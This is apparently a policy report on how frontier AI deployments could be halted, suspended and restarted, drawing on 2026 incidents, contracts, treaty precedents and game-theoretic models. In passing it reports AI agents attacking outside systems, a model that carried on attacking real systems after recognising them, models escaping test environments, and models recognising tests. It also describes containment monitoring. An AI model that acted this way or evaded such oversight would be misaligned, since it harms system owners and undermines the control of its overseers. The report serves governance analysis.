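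A filter aimed at the reported technique would probably have been enough, but Anthropic did not have one on June 12 and trained one while the model was offline. Anthropic reports that the new filter blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Until it was ready, the government could have accepted the risk or asked for a milder restriction, such as a temporary block on security work. Officials would have needed to know which restrictions Anthropic could apply within hours.

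### Restricted access to cyber-capable models

Some customers got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5. On June 26 the government approved its return to a set of American organisations, five days before Fable 5 reopened. Restoring Mythos 5 was presumably easier because Anthropic knew who those customers were.

Project Glasswing gives trusted partners Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity only. After the relaunch, the model was available to a limited number of vetted American organisations working in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to readmit its other partners, including those abroad. A partner could therefore follow every rule and still lose access because of where it was based.

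OpenAI divides access in a similar way, reserving GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

A member expelled from such a programme would have to pass the vetting again, whereas an ordinary customer that loses its account may be able to open another. This depends on the developer's list of members being accurate, and it was not when outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview.

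O'Brien and colleagues consider this weakness in another hypothetical case, in which people use a leaked model to attack a second company's model and get past its filters. The second company considers limiting access to approved customers. Such a limit is useful in a halt only while the approved accounts are secure, and the company concludes that the attackers could break into them, so it cuts off everyone.

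### What the contract allows

An unusual term in OpenAI's custom contract with Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, and OpenAI gave notice on August 28. It proposed to end Cursor's access to its models on November 12, giving 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. It would supply no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken their agreements with OpenAI.

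OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of a breach, and the contract did not require OpenAI to prove one. Such terms are convenient for a model developer but unsettling for anyone who builds on its models. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

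The cut-off would also have been incomplete. OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, and users could have kept them by connecting their own OpenAI accounts or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. They would have lost some convenience because, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, several of Cursor's features depend on models that Cursor supplies. If OpenAI feared that SpaceX would train models on OpenAI's outputs, these routes may not have reassured it much, since the outputs would still have appeared in SpaceX's software.

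OpenAI did not withdraw its models in the end. On November 12 it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX to make the GPT-6 models, including Astra, available in Grok Build (formerly Cursor). The agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The threat to withdraw may have won OpenAI better terms, but outsiders cannot tell how much better because, as Clubic notes, the companies have published almost nothing about these protections.

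Anthropic's block on OpenAI in August 2025 is a clearer example of a suspension for breaking usage rules. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Anthropic had discovered that OpenAI staff used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. AI Central counts both as enforcement of the same rule, but the Windsurf case it describes involved a possible change of owner, much like the later dispute over Cursor.

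These disputes were about competition and trust. Cursor's 76-day notice would have been useless against a dangerous model, because an agent attacking other companies would have finished long before the notice ran out. A coordinated deployment needs a power to suspend access that is separate from the power to end the contract. A workable clause would let the developer act on reasonable suspicion, restrict only the account or feature concerned, and maintain the restriction for a few days while somebody investigates. It would also have to cover customers who have done nothing wrong, because the fault may be in the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing such measures into contracts so that customers know to expect them.

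The terms also have to apply to customers who never sign anything with the developer. When Fable 5 launched on Copilot, Anthropic required permission to keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days so that it could run its safety classifiers. GitHub left the model off by default for business customers, and an administrator who switched it on accepted that condition for the whole organisation (GitHub, 2026). A platform could get customers to agree to emergency suspension in the same way.

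### One model on five paths

Suppose a developer offers a model through its own interface and through two cloud platforms, A and B, and has also published an open-weight version. A software company uses the model on cloud A to run a product that tests clients' security. Everyone has agreed that the model may attack a system only with its owner's consent. At 10 am the developer learns that the product's agents have been attacking systems without their owners' consent.

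The times in the table are invented, and cloud A's time is rather shorter than the four hours AWS took to announce the withdrawal of Fable 5.

| Path | Who can stop it | Contract term | Time needed | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interface | The developer | Right to suspend on reasonable suspicion | 10 minutes | The developer's other models |
| Cloud A | Cloud A, alone or at the developer's request | Duty to act within two hours of a request | 2 hours | The same model on cloud B |
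| Cloud B | Cloud B, alone or at the developer's request | Duty to act within "a reasonable time" | 1 day | Any path still open |
| Security product | The software company, or each client for its own staff | Right to change or remove models | Minutes, if the company cooperates | The product, on another model |
| Open-weight version | Whoever runs each copy | Licence that ends on misuse | No limit | Every copy whose holder ignores the request |

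To carry out a targeted suspension, the developer asks cloud A to block the software company's account, which cuts off the product's access to the model. But the company could open an account on cloud B the same day. To prevent this, the developer needs the right to tell cloud B whom it has suspended. It may first have to learn the company's name from cloud A, which knows its own customers better than the developer does.

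The software company could also connect its product to another developer's model within minutes. If the attacks result from the product's instructions or from the tools its agents can reach, they may well continue, though without the first developer's model. Cloud A could do more to stop them if it also hosts the product's servers and has a contractual right to shut them down.

Now suppose the fault is in the model, so any customer's agents might behave this way. The developer needs a collective halt, and the danger lasts until the last path to the model is closed. Closing its own interface in 10 minutes achieves little if cloud B goes on serving the model until the next morning, because an attacker can use any path that is still open. If both cloud contracts set the two-hour deadline, the model would be gone from every hosted path by noon.

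That still leaves the open-weight version. The developer can remove the download page and cancel the licence, which makes continued use unlawful, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working.

### What a rollback leaves behind

O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" for such models. Cloud platforms can stop offering an open model, but at best this makes it harder for new users to find. In their case of the leaked model, people used it to attack a model that was never leaked, so one company's loss of control can weaken another's safeguards. Developers can dependably apply limits to open weights only before publishing them.

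If the developer hosts the customised versions of a model, it can withdraw them along with the original. It needs a record of every customised version, or it may withdraw the original and leave some of the others running. Where a partner holds a copy of the weights, the developer depends on the partner to stop that copy or roll it back. After a rollback, customers who had trained the newer model further on their own data have to repeat that training on the older one and test the result.

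When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, running sessions ended in an error. Stopping agents immediately is right if the agent itself is dangerous, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records may leave some in the old system and some in the new. Handing the task to an older model is not necessarily safer, because the older model may misunderstand what the newer one was doing. Developers could reduce the damage by first cutting off an agent's access to outside systems, then letting it save its work and write a note on what remains to be done. That takes preparation, and a dangerous agent could misuse the extra minutes.

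Shutting down a model may harm the services that depend on it more than the original problem would. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal could cause deaths or serious economic harm in some industries, and they want developers to agree fallbacks with customers in those industries in advance. A hospital or an energy company would need a fallback from a different developer, because one from the same developer would be of little use if that developer had to stop. A customer may also be in a different country from the people who order the halt. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, responded to the loss of Fable 5 by raising the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee.

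Older models have faults too, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer may need to withdraw previous versions as well if it is unclear whether rolling back would solve the problem. In June, rolling back apparently would not have solved it, because Opus 4.8, which replaced Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities by Anthropic's own account. The change also reduced oversight in Copilot, because Anthropic kept prompts and outputs only for Fable 5. Rolling back a little further would have meant using Claude Opus 4.7, the model that recognised in a test that it had reached real systems and carried on attacking them.

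Developers and platforms also keep removing the models that a rollback would need. GitHub retired six models in September, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the replacements it suggested for them were all newer. A company that wants to be able to roll back has to keep at least one older version running, continue testing it for newly discovered faults, and pay for computing capacity it may never use.

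## Who decides on a halt, whom it covers and what ends it

Companies decided on nearly all the halts of 2026 by themselves. The main exception was the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, which the US government ordered. A joint agreement would have to specify who decides on a halt, how far it extends and what ends it. Rival developers have no such agreement. But governments and browser makers have had to deal with members that broke shared rules, and their decision rules offer some guidance.

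### Four possible decision-makers

The power to stop a participant could belong to the participant itself, the members by vote, an independent auditor or a public authority. The table outlines how each might work. Companies have halted their own work and a government has ordered a halt, but no AI developer is known to have submitted to a members' vote or to an auditor with binding authority.

| Step | The participant itself | Vote of members | Independent auditor | Public authority |
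|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Its own monitoring | A report from any member | The auditor's checks, or a tip-off | Official tests, or a tip-off |
| Provisional stop | Staff pause the activity | The chair suspends the member for a few days | The auditor suspends the participant for a few days | Officials order a stop |
| Hearing | Internal review | The accused answers its competitors | The accused submits evidence | The company replies to officials |
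| Ruling | Management | The other members | The auditor | The agency |
| Appeal | The company's board | An outside arbitrator | An arbitration panel | A court |
| How to block it | Explain the alarm away | Win over enough members | Withhold evidence or end the contract | Lobby, or sue to gain time |
| How to abuse it | Restart early and declare the problem solved | Suspend a competitor | Favour a paying client | Punish a company for political reasons |

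A company can halt its own work faster than anyone else can. Under the rules OpenAI adopted after the attack on Hugging Face, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff from safety, security and research have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt makes sense when the pause affects one workload and is easy to reverse.

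The later steps are weaker. Researchers who want a training run to continue help decide whether it does, and no outsider can appeal a decision to continue. OpenAI already had a board committee overseeing safety before the attack. Mowshowitz, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, says that either the company kept the committee uninformed or the committee failed to act.

A members' vote requires a membership body, and the most likely one is still in preparation. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The planned Standards Authority for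 Frontier AI (SAFA) would support testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, clarify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The reported plans don't include a power to stop a member.

SAFA's founders are modelling it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). FINRA can suspend or expel a firm, which can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission and finally to a court. Expulsion is a serious penalty because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA. A developer expelled from SAFA, however, could go on selling its models.

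Votes in a small body are also easy to block. With three members and the accused not voting, both of the others must agree for a majority, so one competitor friendly to the accused can prevent a halt. More members would help, but Meta, xAI and Nvidia opposed SAFA, according to Mowshowitz. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. 李 also reports fears that SAFA could shut out some competitors, especially open-source developers. Those fears would be more reasonable if SAFA could suspend members.

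An outside auditor has no competing product, so it should be a fairer judge of the facts, but critics doubt that it would be independent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators with desks at Anthropic will either end up applying for jobs there or be outmatched. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

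A developer that hires its own auditor could end the contract after an unwelcome ruling, which would be a serious weakness if the auditor had the power to order a halt. A joint agreement could pay the auditor from a common fund for a fixed term and prevent any single developer from dismissing it. But a secure auditor might stop companies too readily, since people would blame it for a danger it missed, while others would bear the losses from an unnecessary halt. It would probably be better to let the auditor establish the facts and order a stop of a few days, and to have a separate panel decide on anything longer.

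Finding that panel would be hard because experts with no ties to any of the parties are evidently scarce. According to 李, the possible scientific advisers for SAFA include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's AI testing centre. The organisers had not approached everyone under discussion.

A public authority can stop a company that never joined an agreement. When the US government acted against Fable 5, it skipped most of the steps in the table. It gave Anthropic no detailed findings to answer and announced no appeal procedure. Officials could have ordered a short provisional stop and given their reasons at a hearing a few days later.

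The administration may prefer to leave such decisions to the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, head of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. A public authority would still have to intervene if a company ignored that body's ruling, because the other members could not force the company to stop.

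### One company's fault or a shared danger

A targeted suspension stops only the company in breach and lets the others keep working, which rewards compliance. If every breach stopped everyone, a company that had fallen behind could break a minor limit, report itself and use the halt to catch up with the leaders.

A collective halt makes more sense when similar models are likely to have the same fault. If only one goes offline, its customers will move to the others, and the danger will continue there.

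The scope of a halt affects whether rivals report each other. A developer gains customers when a competitor is suspended, so targeted suspensions encourage weak accusations. Under a collective halt, a developer that reports a competitor also stops its own models, so it may say nothing. An agreement that always used the same scope would therefore be predictably biased toward either weak accusations or silence, which is one reason to choose the scope based on the cause of the breach.

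| What investigators find | Who should stop |
|---|---|
| A company skipped a waiting period or misled an evaluator | That company |
| A contractor's test environment let models reach the internet | Every developer's tests in that environment |
| Other developers' models behave as dangerously in the same test | Every model that does so |
| The cause is still unknown | The company in breach at once, and the others if the risk is high enough |

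The break-ins during Irregular's tests show why investigators need to separate these causes. Several developers shared the faulty environment, so a halt on tests there should have covered all of them. But the models reacted differently once they were out of it, so a halt on the models themselves would have had to distinguish even between models from the same company.

When the cause is unknown, the decision to stop a competitor's model depends on the chance *p* that it has the same fault, the expected harm *H* from leaving it running during the investigation if it does, and the loss *C* from stopping it. Stopping the model is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*H*.

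Suppose a week's halt would cost a competitor and its customers $20 million, and leaving a faulty model running for that week would do $400 million of harm on average. The threshold for halting is then a 5 per cent chance that the competitor's model shares the fault. If investigators put that chance at 20 per cent, the competitor should stop.

Suppose the competitor's model passes a test that detects the fault in 90 per cent of faulty models and never fails a sound one. The chance of a fault falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4 per cent, and the model can return. If the test detects the fault in only half of faulty models, perhaps because models can detect that they are being tested, the chance falls only to 11 per cent and the halt should continue.

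These numbers are invented, and real estimates of *H* would be very rough. Still, the calculation suggests that a collective halt can start on a fairly small suspicion if the possible harm is large, but should end for each model separately, as soon as good evidence clears that model.

### Treaty law after a material breach

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, covers breaches of agreements between states. It applies only to a material breach, which means repudiating a treaty without a legal ground or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose, so a late report would rarely qualify.

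If one party to a multilateral treaty commits a material breach, the others can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or among all the parties. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other state can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret arms build-up might. The offender has no vote in these decisions. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must normally notify the others and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency.

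Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007. In 2011, the United States and its NATO allies chose the targeted response. They stopped carrying out some obligations towards Russia, such as sharing data, but continued to apply the treaty among the other members.

In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had acted too early when it tried to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube. Hungary gave notice in May 1992, but Czechoslovakia did not breach the treaty until it diverted the river that October. An AI agreement would need to specify whether preparing to cross a limit, for instance by scheduling a prohibited training run, already counts as a breach.

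Suspending a treaty differs from halting an AI deployment in an important way, because it releases states from their limits. When the United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in February 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, it freed itself to develop such missiles too. The treaty ended that August. If AI developers copied this rule, one company's breach would allow the others to drop their safeguards.

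An AI agreement should therefore keep its safety limits binding after a breach, and a suspended company should lose only benefits such as model access and shared research. The Vienna Convention is a partial precedent. Its rules on suspension for breach do not apply to provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so a state cannot use its enemy's mistreatment of prisoners to justify its own.

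### The return of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that Iran's allies could not block a response to a breach. The United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions under Resolution 2231. If a participant in the deal reported significant non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so a veto could help restore the sanctions but could not block them.

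France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on August 28, 2025. On September 19, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also received four. The sanctions returned on September 27, New York time.

The rule worked as its drafters intended, but Iran, Russia and China rejected the result as invalid. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a cloud platform disputed a suspension and kept hosting the developer's model. Disputes can also arise over who may invoke the rule. When the United States tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, most Council members held that it was no longer a participant and had no right to do so. An agreement among developers should say whether a company that has left, or is itself suspended,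 may still report others.

An AI agreement could use the same default, with a suspension after a confirmed alarm continuing unless the members voted to lift it, so that delay would not help the company in breach. But if there were three rivals and the accused could not vote, either of the other two could keep a competitor offline. The states that restored the sanctions on Iran were not competing with it to sell nuclear technology. Developers would therefore need an auditor to confirm the breach before the default applied. Thirty days would also be far too long to wait while agents were attacking someone.

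The mechanism also makes sanctions much easier to restore than to lift, because lifting them again requires a new resolution, which a permanent member can veto. Under such a rule, a company that had fixed its fault could remain suspended because one competitor objected, so the agreement has to include another way to end a suspension.

### How browser makers withdraw trust

Web browser makers, for example, can act against a rule-breaker without a vote. When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks a digital certificate that confirms the site's identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker keeps its own list of the authorities it trusts. If an authority breaks the rules, browser makers can remove it from their lists. Their browsers then show warnings on sites that use its certificates, which drives visitors away.

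In March 2017, Google engineers proposed withdrawing trust from Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, after investigating certificates that Symantec had issued improperly. Google put the number at 30,000 or more, while Symantec said it was 127. Google changed its plan after months of public discussion. Its Chrome browser stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. By then, Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. In October, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, postponed the last step of its own withdrawal of trust because more than 1 per cent of the top million websites still used the certificates.

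Google was gentler with the customers of another authority, Entrust. It announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing repeated compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome would still trust certificates issued before the cut-off date until they expired, so websites had time to change supplier. Mozilla did the same with a slightly later cut-off date. Entrust then sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo.

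In both cases browser makers acted on a series of failures documented in public incident reports, and they gave websites months to change supplier. But in 2011, after an intruder used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to create false certificates for Google and other sites, the main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days. An AI agreement could likewise suspend a participant gradually for repeated late reports and immediately for an attack in progress.

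Cloud platforms are most like browser makers, since each platform can decide whether to keep offering a developer's model. But they have more conflicts of interest, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft build their own models and earn money from hosting other developers' models. Changing models can also be harder than replacing a website's certificate with an equivalent one, because a business may have to rebuild and retest its product. And a cloud platform cannot stop a developer from training and using a model on its own computers, just as a browser maker cannot stop a certificate authority from operating.

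### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, 2026, is the closest thing to a common agreement among the leading American developers. President Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord therefore does not cover two of the platforms best placed to carry out a halt.

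Mowshowitz reproduces the text, which fits on one page. Each company should have internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to prevent the models from hacking into systems. It should also have an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and a board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text allows that laws may later require these steps.

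The Accord has no procedure for dealing with a signatory's breach. It specifies no trigger, judge or penalty, and no action for the other five companies to take if one fails. It is also unclear what would count as a breach. If a company's agents attacked an outsider, the company could argue that it had kept its promise to have controls and that the controls had failed this time.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method. Two auditors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same conduct. The accord is also not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding", as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

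On December 3, members of the administration's task force met the six companies to set dates, which CNA reports from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
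| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates are an improvement because outsiders will see whether a company has announced a process or named an auditor. However, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. The companies have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The published terms set no consequence for a missed date.

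The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* finds that the four commitments add little to what the developers had already promised. It says the regular meetings could be more important, because they may let companies cooperate on safety with less fear of competition law. Those meetings would also be a good place to negotiate a breach clause. The companies could start by agreeing to tell the other signatories about a serious incident within a day, which would be much easier to accept than a duty to stop.

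### What a company must show before it restarts

A halt should end when the company has removed the danger, so somebody has to decide what evidence is enough to show that it has. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case sets out specific claims with the evidence for each, so a reviewer can find the weak ones.

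On September 28, while its second training pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed something similar for AI. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because models develop new abilities in ways that are hard to predict.

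OpenAI's guidelines are more concrete, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of their agents' actions and use in-training versions of the model to look for ways out of its environment. They would also track whether models recognise tests, and block further work if recognition passes a set level. A live monitoring system would alert someone on call and could pause a training run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so meeting them would not by itself justify releasing the model or using it internally.

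A case for restarting also has to identify what caused the breach. OpenAI and the outside investigators gave different explanations of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the right repair depended on which explanation was correct. When explanations conflict like this, the company should have to show that its repairs would work under either one.

Some of OpenAI's later testing addresses how the attack came about. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the teams of models that continuously test its containment also try to contact agents they should be unable to reach. The post says OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

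But OpenAI makes these decisions itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review them, and a board committee may oversee them. In a joint agreement, an outside evaluator should certify the restart case, preferably not the one that approved the safeguards that failed. The other developers could have a few days to look for flaws in the case before the evaluator rules. They have the expertise and a strong motive to find flaws, but that motive could also lead them to reject a good case, so they should not have a vote.

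A suspended company can resume work in stages. OpenAI did this inside its own systems in August, when it restored a more limited and secure way of running code and assessed workloads one at a time. It moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first, according to Help Net Security. A suspended developer could similarly resume safety research first, then internal use, then access for vetted customers, and finally general release. Each stage would provide evidence for the next, and a new breach would send the company back at least one stage.

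Time limits should differ for the company in breach and the other participants. The offender's suspension should last until it has made its case for readmission, because the company could withhold evidence and wait if the suspension lapsed automatically. The suspension should be reviewed regularly so that a competitor cannot keep the company out indefinitely. A collective halt should lapse unless the panel renews it, because companies that stayed within the limits should not have to prove their innocence repeatedly.

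The table applies this to an invented case in which one developer's agents attack an outside company.

| Time | Developer in breach | Other developers with similar models |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Stops the affected activity unless it can rule out a breach | Receive notice of the alarm |
| Day 3 | The stop lapses unless the auditor confirms the breach from separate evidence | Finish running the same test, and stop any model that fails |
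| Day 10 | The panel holds a hearing and rules on the suspension | The panel decides whether to extend the halt to models whose results are unclear |
| Day 30 | The panel reviews the restart case, and the suspension continues if the case is inadequate | The halt lapses unless the panel publishes new evidence for renewing it |

Day 3 may be too early for an auditor who has to read millions of records, so an agreement could allow one short extension. A panel might keep renewing a collective halt out of caution. Requiring a larger majority at each renewal would make that harder, but it could end a justified halt before anyone understood the fault.

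## Competition and the incentive to keep going

If the companies that keep an agreement stop work while the one that broke it carries on, the halt rewards the breach. The offender can take its rivals' customers and pull ahead in research while they wait, and a fair hearing would not change that. A halt deters a company from breaking the agreement only if the company expects to lose something by doing so. It might lose access to models, customers or computing power, or the benefit of its rivals' restraint, because they speed up too once they find out.

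### When keeping the agreement pays

Economists treat the choice to keep or break an agreed limit as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can react to each other's past choices. Suppose several developers make this choice every month. A developer earns *c* a month while everyone complies and *d* in a month when it secretly breaks the limit. The others detect a breach with probability *q*. If they do, cooperation ends the next month and the developer earns *r* a month from then on. The developer gives next month's profit a weight of *D* relative to this month's.

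A developer that always complies earns *c* + *Dc* + *D*²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − *D*). If it breaks the limit once, it earns *d* now and then expects either *r* or *c* every month, depending on whether the others noticed. Its total is

*d* + *D* × [*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *c*]/(1 − *D*)

Compliance pays if *c*/(1 − *D*) is at least as large as this. Multiplying both totals by (1 − *D*) and collecting terms gives

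*D* × *q* × (*c* − *r*) ≥ (1 − *D*) × (*d* − *c*)

The left side reflects what the developer expects to lose later, and the right side reflects what it gains immediately. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) makes the same comparison for two sellers who have agreed to keep prices high. A safety agreement has the same incentive problem as a price cartel, and the same measures help both.

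With *c* = 3, *d* = 6 and *r* = 1, a developer with *D* = 0.9 complies if the chance of detection is at least 17 per cent a month. At *D* = 0.6 the others have to catch every breach, and at *D* = 0.5 even certain detection does not make the developer comply. A developer with *D* = 0.9 is already impatient, since it values a dollar a year away at only 28 cents. But *D* also falls if a developer thinks the race may soon be over, because it has less reason to care what its rivals do next year.

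The penalty matters as much as the detection rate. The table shows, for different values of *r*, the lowest monthly chance of detection at which a participant does better by complying than by breaking the limits.

| Monthly profit after detection | *D* = 0.9 | *D* = 0.6 | *D* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 | 17% | 100% | Impossible |
| 0 | 11% | 67% | 100% |

If the compliant companies stop and the offender does not, *r* may rise above *c*. If it does, the left side of the condition becomes negative, and better detection makes a breach more attractive.

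These figures assume a permanent penalty, but a suspension would normally end. If the developer returned to earning *c* after twelve months, the required detection rate at *D* = 0.9 would rise from 17 to 23 per cent. It would be 36 per cent with a six-month penalty and 62 per cent with a three-month one. A one-month suspension would not deter this developer even with perfect detection. Short suspensions are sensible while somebody checks an alarm, but they need to be backed by a heavier penalty.

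False alarms weaken deterrence as well. If there is a chance *f* each month that cooperation ends although nobody broke the limit, the condition becomes

*D* × (*q* − *f*) × (*c* − *r*) ≥ (1 − *D* + *D* × *f*) × (*d* − *c*)

At *D* = 0.9, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate raises the required detection rate from 17 to 29 per cent. Participants who comply already face a 5 per cent risk of punishment, so only the risk above that discourages a breach. Keeping the agreement is also worth less, because false alarms will end it after twenty months on average even if nobody breaks it. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies players who cannot observe each other's strategies directly and punish only when a statistical test gives them enough evidence of cheating. That approach also depends on keeping the false-alarm rate low.

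The model treats all developers and all months as identical, so a lead gained by cheating disappears when cooperation ends. It leaves out the harm a breach does to the public and to compliant rivals. It also assumes that companies choose to break limits, but in most of the 2026 incidents a company's AI models did something the company had not intended. A penalty cannot deter such accidents the way it deters deliberate breaches, though it can still make a developer more careful about its test environments.

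### What makes companies cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analysed this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), before any frontier pledges existed. They argue that if one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. The companies can end up in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous products.

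They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely: a company trusts the others to cooperate, gains a lot if everybody does, loses little if it cooperates alone, and gains little by cheating on cooperative rivals, and everyone does badly if all of them cheat. In the repeated game, the last two correspond to a low *d* and a low *r*. The loss from cooperating alone does not appear in the compliance condition, but it matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to join.

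Askell and colleagues think repeated interaction helps companies cooperate, because they can build trust early and retaliate later. They warn that this benefit shrinks if progress comes in sudden jumps, since a company that is years ahead after one breakthrough need not worry about retaliation. Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They accept that this may be wrong, because latecomers in many industries do better by copying the leader and avoiding its mistakes.

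*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the risk of disaster to the companies' calculations. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (an all-out race), while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g* between zero and one. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

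Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), permanent pacing is not stable, because either firm would do better by racing. If the risk is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. Between these values both are stable, so two firms that would be better off pacing can still get stuck in a race. This middle range widens as β increases.

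In one example from the middle range, a leader considers slowing down while its rival races. It would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slowed down and 0.3448 if it raced at once. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but a company that cares only about profit would still race. The firms can avoid this race if each threatens to race for ever once the other does, the same punishment as in the repeated game.

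Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and a firm can hide its internal progress for six months, the firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. In the middle range, when the risk also stays low enough for racing to be a credible threat, pacing lasts only if the period of secrecy is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it. This would work only if rivals heard promptly what the evaluators found, and no current agreement is known to provide for that.

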